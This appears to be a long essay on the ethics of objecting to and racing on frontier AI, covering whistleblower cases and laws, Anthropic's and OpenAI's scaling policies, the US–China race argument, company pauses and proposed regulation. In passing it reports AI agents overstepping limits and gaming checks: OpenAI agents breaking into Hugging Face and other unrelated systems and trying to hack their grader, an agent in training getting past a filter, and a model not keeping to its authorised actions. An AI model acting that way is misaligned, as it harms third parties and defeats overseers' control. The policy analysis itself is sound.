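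When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, Groves had it reclassified as secret. An officer told Szilard that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. Project officials also compiled lists of the signers, marking each as "Important" or "Not Important" and often noting the date their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published Szilard's petition online with notes on the signers, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation.

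### What happened to Roger Boisjoly

Boisjoly testified to the Challenger commission and gave it his memos. Thiokol then kept him away from NASA and from much of the work on redesigning the booster joint, and colleagues shunned him. He went on sick leave in 1986 with post-traumatic stress and never returned to the company. He sued Thiokol, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 1988. That year the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for scientific freedom and responsibility. He later worked as a forensic engineer and lectured on engineering ethics until his death in 2012.

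Thiokol also demoted McDonald after he told the commission about the engineers' opposition. When members of Congress threatened the company's NASA contracts, it promoted him and put him in charge of the redesign. De George makes the duty to go public depend partly on the harm to the whistleblower, and these two careers show how much that harm can depend on outside protection.

### Legal protection for AI workers

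In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024. The signers complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks the signers feared were not yet illegal.

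California responded to this problem with SB 53, which Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists as in force since 1 January 2026. The European Union's AI Act extended the EU's existing whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. A US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still pending in Congress in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, had tried to speed it through the Senate in late September. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

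| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | Proposed US federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules | Breaches of the AI Act | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law and failures to respond to a specific danger |
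| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority to act | The employer or a public authority, and in some cases the public | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |

California's SB 53 (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model escaping its developer's control. An employee who reports such a danger needs only reasonable cause to believe it exists, which is much easier to show than De George's fourth condition. She can give the attorney general technical details without publishing them, so the law would also help an objector who is worried about a rival.

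If an employee alleging retaliation shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the law requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Without this rule, such disputes are hard to settle. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies.

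Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the objector monthly updates and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter. None of these requirements halts the activity the employee objected to. Monthly updates could also come too late for an urgent objection. On that schedule, Szilard might have received his first update after the bombing of Nagasaki. SB 53's AI provisions do not protect employees who take their concerns to the press, whereas the EU directive can, for example when the danger is imminent or earlier reports to the authorities brought no appropriate action.

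### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Because he built models rather than overseeing them, SB 53's AI provisions probably would not have covered him.

In posts on X, Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself and surpass people. He said many at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff did understand, but believed they had to build it themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his objection that nobody should launch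 this gamble "from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat system). This objection disputes premise 5, the right to decide for everyone.

Jacob Coxon said current models posed no risk of extinction, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. But according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he worried that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners, and that they were using excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. He suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary.

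Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about what the company's researchers believed. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also supported Coxon. Senate negotiators were debating new safety rules at the time, and Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) linked growing alarm about AI to the resignation. But lawmakers had already called for stricter oversight after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so it is hard to tell how much difference Coxon made.

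Hubinger's reply supports the claim that people building AI fear it could kill everyone, but it does not establish that their fear is correct. Coxon therefore did not clearly have a duty to speak under De George's fourth condition. De George would also ask whether Coxon had exhausted the internal routes, which would have been difficult in four months at Anthropic. Davis's theory fits Coxon's case better, because he had helped make the models more capable and said he could no longer be part of it. His posts reported attitudes rather than technical methods, so they gave rivals little help.

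Leaving also made him more credible. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he quit two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from raising the company's valuation.

### Staying to prevent something worse

Hubinger and Marks agreed with much of what Coxon said but remained at Anthropic. One defence of staying is that a replacement would be less careful. This applies the rival premise to a single employee, where, as the case of George the chemist showed, it is more plausible than for a whole programme.

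In one version of the cracked-reactor case, imported electricity reduces the deaths from a shutdown to 200, while running the reactor causes an expected 500. A careless replacement for the safety engineer would raise the chance of a release from 1% to 1.3%, so if she resigns and the reactor keeps running, the expected toll rises to 650. If her public resignation leads parliament to shut the reactor down, the toll falls to 200. Resigning is better than staying and achieving nothing only if it has more than a 1 in 3 chance of causing a shutdown.

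If staying would give her a 20% chance of winning the argument from inside, her resignation would need about a 47% chance of success. But her presence might also reassure parliament that the reactor is well run, making a shutdown less likely. A company can similarly point to respected safety researchers as evidence that it is careful, even if it rarely takes their advice. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an expert stays because she thinks the programme is safe or because she thinks it would be worse without her.

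The argument that an objector who leaves will simply be replaced is also weaker when many people use it. One engineer may be easy to replace, but a programme that lost most of its careful engineers at once might have to slow down. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work. Each of them could truthfully say that leaving on their own would change little.

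An objector who stays can limit how much credibility she gives the programme. She can refuse to sign safety claims she doubts, as McDonald did, and ask that any published assessment include her dissent. She can also decide in advance what would make her leave, and tell a colleague, because her reasons for staying will seem stronger as the danger grows. If her objections never change a decision, she may have become an official dissenter like Ball.

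## The argument at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he complained that AI companies use fear of one another, and of China, to justify moving faster. The companies publish their reasons in policies and essays, so readers can test each premise of this necessity argument while people are still making it.

### The pledge to pause and its removal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a voluntary set of conditional commitments on catastrophic risks. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further, and if its safeguards fell behind its models, it would pause training. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the 2024 edition as keeping a commitment "not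 to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Under such a rule, a finding that safeguards are inadequate stops the programme, and nobody has to win an argument about rivals first.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. It argued that the danger depends on many developers, so their combined risk is what matters. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic said the least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

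Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons for the change in its announcement. Its models now passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Governments had done less than the company had hoped. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards that the old policy foresaw. A RAND report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, called its highest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

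A personal defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2023 text allowed the company to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. That exception was close to Walzer's supreme emergency, but under the 2026 reasoning a careless American competitor would be enough to justify loosening the rules.

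The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't keep. It also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic can hardly dismiss this worry, since it credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months.

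### What a lone pause would do

Anthropic justified dropping the pledge with the rival premise, in this case that competing companies would carry on anyway. As in the example of the careful and reckless laboratories, that premise isn't enough on its own. Anthropic also has to show that its work makes its competitors safer or protects people from what they build.

The claim about safety research fits badly with what Anthropic's chief executive has written since. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. A company that stopped training more capable models could still study its existing ones. Its research would become less relevant as rivals moved ahead, and without new products the company might struggle to fund the work. Anthropic may therefore be right about a pause of several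 years, but its claim is much weaker for a pause of several months.

Dario Amodei's main answer is what he calls the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that when a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done so, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He also expects careful developers to supply tools for defending against carelessly built AI.

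Amodei concedes a tension in this strategy, since a company has more influence when it leads the field, but leading also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races and drawing others into both, one towards responsible practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks this is not worth it if even the best resulting practices are still inadequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can have this influence from second place.

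Mowshowitz's last point challenges premise 3. If a company just behind the leader could do most of the same good, Anthropic only needs to be near the frontier, not at it. A defender could reply that rivals copy the leader because it is winning customers and staff, and that a company that deliberately fell behind would soon lose both. Either way, if Anthropic's success has sped up its competitors, Anthropic has partly created the race it cites as a necessity.

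### When Anthropic would still wait

The latest version of the policy found for this period is 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026. Its appendix on competitors describes three situations in which Anthropic has made a commitment.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
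| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

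A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and the acceleration seems likely to continue.

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic expects this situation, and Amodei has written that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In such a race, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing". In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but a company always has that freedom, and the old pledge was valuable because it limited Anthropic's discretion.

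The appendix also shifts the burden of proof. The old rule required adequate safeguards before Anthropic could go ahead, while the appendix requires a delay only if there is clear evidence about Anthropic's lead or strong evidence about its competitors' precautions. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies, and in those cases the appendix does not require a delay.

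The commitment in the second row is more promising than it looks. It is a public offer to be careful if everyone else is, and a government in a stag hunt should make that offer. A company that would rather be careful but fears being the only one can accept by publishing evidence about its own safeguards. The weakness is the word "every", since one secretive developer in China or the United States would stop the commitment from applying.

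### OpenAI's clause on rival releases

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. The version of April 2025 allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first meet four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that the risks have changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
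3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic changed its policy because of what rivals might do. This is an advantage, because the missile gap showed how wrong such forecasts can be. But the clause's fourth condition is weak, because almost any precaution is more protective than none. If a rival releases a system with no safeguards, only the third condition prevents OpenAI from dropping most of its own.

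The third condition relies on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the risk a company adds to what others already impose. Suppose existing systems carry a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and a new one carries an independent 2% chance. The total risk rises to 11.8%. The company can fairly say that most of the danger comes from others, but with eight billion people alive, the added 1.8 points amount to 144 million expected deaths. If ten companies each added a system like this, the total would be about 26%. Premise 4 therefore needs an absolute estimate of the harm the programme adds, which a comparison with what others have done cannot replace.

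Anthropic partly accepts this. Under its policy, it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. When it relies on a marginal-risk argument, it must also describe its competitors' precautions, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to persuade governments to act.

OpenAI's clause may not last. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI still used the framework's categories when it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

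### Who decides inside the companies

| | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, normally | Internal experts, who draft a risk report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision promptly, but need not approve it |
| Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role | The same experts | The chief executive and the officer, with the explicit approval of the board and the trust | The board or the trust can withhold approval |
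| OpenAI, under the 2025 framework | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | The chief executive or someone he designates | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, can reverse them |

Anthropic's officer is an employee responsible for carrying out the policy. The trust is a separate body whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. Formally, the officer can withhold approval of a model, while OpenAI's group can only advise. However, Anthropic's policy sets out no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

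The rule in the second row of the table sensibly requires more people to agree to a decision that relies on what rivals are doing than to an ordinary one. This makes it harder for a chief executive to use rivals' actions as a shortcut. However, the rule depends on someone admitting that marginal risk played "a major role" in the decision.

Outsiders have less power. Anthropic must commission an external review if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the trust requests a review. The reviewers may publish their disagreements but cannot stop the company from proceeding. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who are supposed to have the same access as employees, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. According to Mowshowitz, neither company has given them quite that much access, because both have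 trade secrets to protect.

None of these arrangements gives a say to the people who would suffer in a catastrophe. Even if every director and trustee approved of a risk, premise 5 would still require a reason why a company's officers may accept it for everyone else. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes this his main question about Amodei's proposals, asking whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei answers that it should not do so alone, and he wants the law to take over part of the job.

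### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him to slow the improvement of AI models. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

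He had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He argued that models in 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying their faults, so developers would have had little use for the extra time. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries with government support, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He called this "pacing" and said it did not mean halting training.

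In his November essay, he explains why he still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing this, he writes, "we would stop".

These reasons support different conclusions. The danger from authoritarian states is an argument against stopping unilaterally, and it would no longer apply if those states stopped too. The other two reasons would apply even if every country took part. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Without an answer, nobody can tell whether a treaty would change his mind.

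Premise 1 rests mainly on the danger from authoritarian states. In an analysis of where the competition might stand in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules that govern it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. These are Walzer's questions about what defeat would bring. A Chinese lead of a few months in writing software would be a commercial setback, whereas permanent military control by a dictatorship could threaten the community itself. Premise 1 therefore needs an account of how the first would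 lead to the second. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

AI's benefits matter because people die waiting for them. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year, a year's delay would mean 10 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. It would easily meet that threshold for someone who thinks the danger is 10% and that a year of research would remove even a tenth of it, but not for someone who thinks the danger is one in a million.

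Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he gives no number in the opening argument of either essay. His claim is compatible with his colleague Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade only if Hubinger expects people to make the wrong choices. Amodei's claim is about the risk if everyone chooses well, but premise 4 is about the risk the programme will actually pose, including the mistakes its managers and rivals will make.

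The promise to stop has the same gap. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how he would find out if he were wrong. Because Amodei promises to stop only if his own belief changes, the decision stays with the person who has the most reason not to change his mind. Lord Coleridge's question about who is to judge the necessity applies here too. Amodei could make the promise firmer by naming a test result that would require him to stop, or a group of people who would decide.

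### How much slowing the lead allows

Amodei thinks the United States can slow down only as far as its lead over China permits. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said it was "absolutely correct" that if the United States slowed itself down, China would overtake it. He wanted export controls on chips to widen the lead, so that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that time on safety.

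This ties the premise about rivals to a quantity people can estimate, the length of the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind. A quarter of that lead, the proportion Amodei gives, would allow a delay of about seven weeks.

The same analysis suggests this is too pessimistic, because Chinese developers partly rely on American progress. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and benefit from leaked ideas and smuggled chips. Without this help, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might stay the same or even grow. Restricting computing power or the use of AI in research would shrink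 the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

These estimates are uncertain, and the two policies have different effects. Holding back a finished model gives evaluators time to test it, but its developer can keep building the next one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI had not released. Holding back finished models, the policy that most easily preserves the lead, may therefore do less about dangers that arise inside a laboratory.

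Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the two countries' computing power. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much as China, which it equates to a lead of one to two years, and argues that safety rules would cost too little to matter much. By contrast, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks President Trump's instinct to keep racing is right.

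Zilan Qian, who writes about Chinese AI, has raised a different objection, that if safety has to wait for a comfortable lead, the lead will never be large enough. A country six months ahead can say it needs a year, and once it is a year ahead, it can say its rival is catching up. Amodei's quarter partly answers this, because even a small lead would then allow some delay. A government could answer it more fully by announcing in advance how large a lead would be enough and what it would do once it had one.

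Trying to widen the lead may also push the rival to race harder. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, applies a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to Amodei's plan. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. Having fewer chips does not end the sprint, which stops only when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more. Yet by the newspaper's count, the September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing.

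The newspaper also doubts that anyone could verify a limit on recursive self-improvement. Arms treaties could cap missiles because satellites can count them, but a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Soviet leaders faced the same difficulty with American biological weapons plants, and assumed the worst. Inspectors inside the data centres might be able to tell the difference, but a country that fears spying will be reluctant to admit them.

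Neither government has agreed to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump opposed a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto). Chinese advisers also rejected a slowdown in December. Each side's refusal gives the other a reason to believe the rival premise. It does not prove that both would refuse a joint limit, since Trump was rejecting a slowdown by America and the newspaper was objecting to a plan that included tighter controls on chips for China. The two governments did agree that autumn to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is at least a start on the kind of information-sharing favoured in the Leuven model.

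### Companies that slowed down anyway

While the argument about lone pauses went on, OpenAI paused several times without waiting for its rivals. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company says it suspended deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks in August. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

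The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced that it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

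In all these cases evidence of danger outweighed the pressure to compete, at least for a time. The 2025 framework helps explain the August pauses, since it requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. For a release like GPT-6.1 Astra, the Safety Advisory Group would formally make a recommendation, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his delegate would decide. The public accounts describe what prompted the decisions, but not whether the group asked for them or the leadership acted first. Either way, nobody outside OpenAI forced it to stop, and the same leaders could decide when to resume.

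Anthropic's pause in November was different because no accident came before it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the delay ran from November to January, and Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by then. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, more than 100 others were to follow, and the company had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

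Amodei presented the delay as the company's own choice rather than a response to any objection, but the delay still weakens the case for dropping the 2023 pledge. Anthropic had argued that a developer pausing alone might make the world less safe, yet it judged that a short pause alone would make the world safer. These positions are consistent only if the length of the pause matters, in which case Anthropic could have promised short pauses unconditionally and applied its argument about rivals only to long ones.

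Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei describes this as a small, experimental step towards a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, whereas Amodei's speed limit would control how fast companies reach a given level of capability. A limit on capability implies that at some point nobody needs a more powerful system, and most versions of the race argument include no such point. But a flexible limit would hold only as long as the people able to raise it chose not to, and a government that believes in winning the race will want to raise it before its rivals do.

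Employees had been pressing for something similar. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for the ability to control the pace of frontier AI development, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Most of the signers were probably not overseers, but so many signatures make it harder for an executive to claim that only outsiders want the option of slowing down.

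### Who profits from the argument

Many critics suspect that the companies' warnings serve their own interests. Karpf notes that Anthropic was already winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic as the leader. UA.News reports that the company went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion in the largest flotation in history.

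The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would strangle new companies that cannot afford them, and might hold back open-source models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's. Economists have long observed that established firms can capture the agencies that regulate them. Trump took the opposite view, asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

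A selfish motive does not refute an argument, but it is a reason for outsiders to check the evidence themselves. The commercial explanation also fits some of the facts poorly. An established firm trying to protect itself would normally ask for rules that delay its rivals and shield it from liability if it complies. Anthropic delayed its own next model without requiring its rivals to delay theirs, and Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with the new rules.

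Commercial interest can distort the case for continuing at least as much as the case for regulation. A company that has just raised $81.3 billion has investors who expect new models. If it tells them that stopping would let China take the lead, they have a strong financial incentive to believe it. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and sees this as a reason to entrust Amodei with less power.

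### Who can compel a stop

Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor who found a dangerous model could report it but would depend on the company to act.

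State laws in California and New York go a little further by requiring large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The public can hold a company to what it publishes, but California's SB 53 does not authorise an official to halt a training run.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers that refuse face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to models on the European market, so a company could comply by withdrawing its model from Europe and continue training in the United States, although few would readily give up so many customers.

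Opponents of the technology have also gone to court to try to halt its development. An injunction would bind a company regardless of its own policy. But judges can generally order a company to stop only if it has breached a legal duty, and much of what worries the critics is not yet illegal. The plaintiffs would also have to show that a future danger is real enough to act on, and Hungary's case over the dam failed on this point.

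Amodei's proposed federal law would fill part of this gap. UA.News reports that companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. The speed limit on recursive self-improvement would restrict development itself. Lotz says Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

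A ban on release would come too late to prevent an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, so the regulator would also need the power to block training or internal use when a company's risk assessment is inadequate. An overseer with this veto could mistakenly delay a cure or, if the rival premise is true, give away part of the lead. But it would have no shares in the company and no product to launch, and its decisions would bind every American developer, so none of them could say that it was being asked to pause alone.

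Whether Congress will pass such a law is uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), and calls for restrictions are growing. But Trump could veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him.
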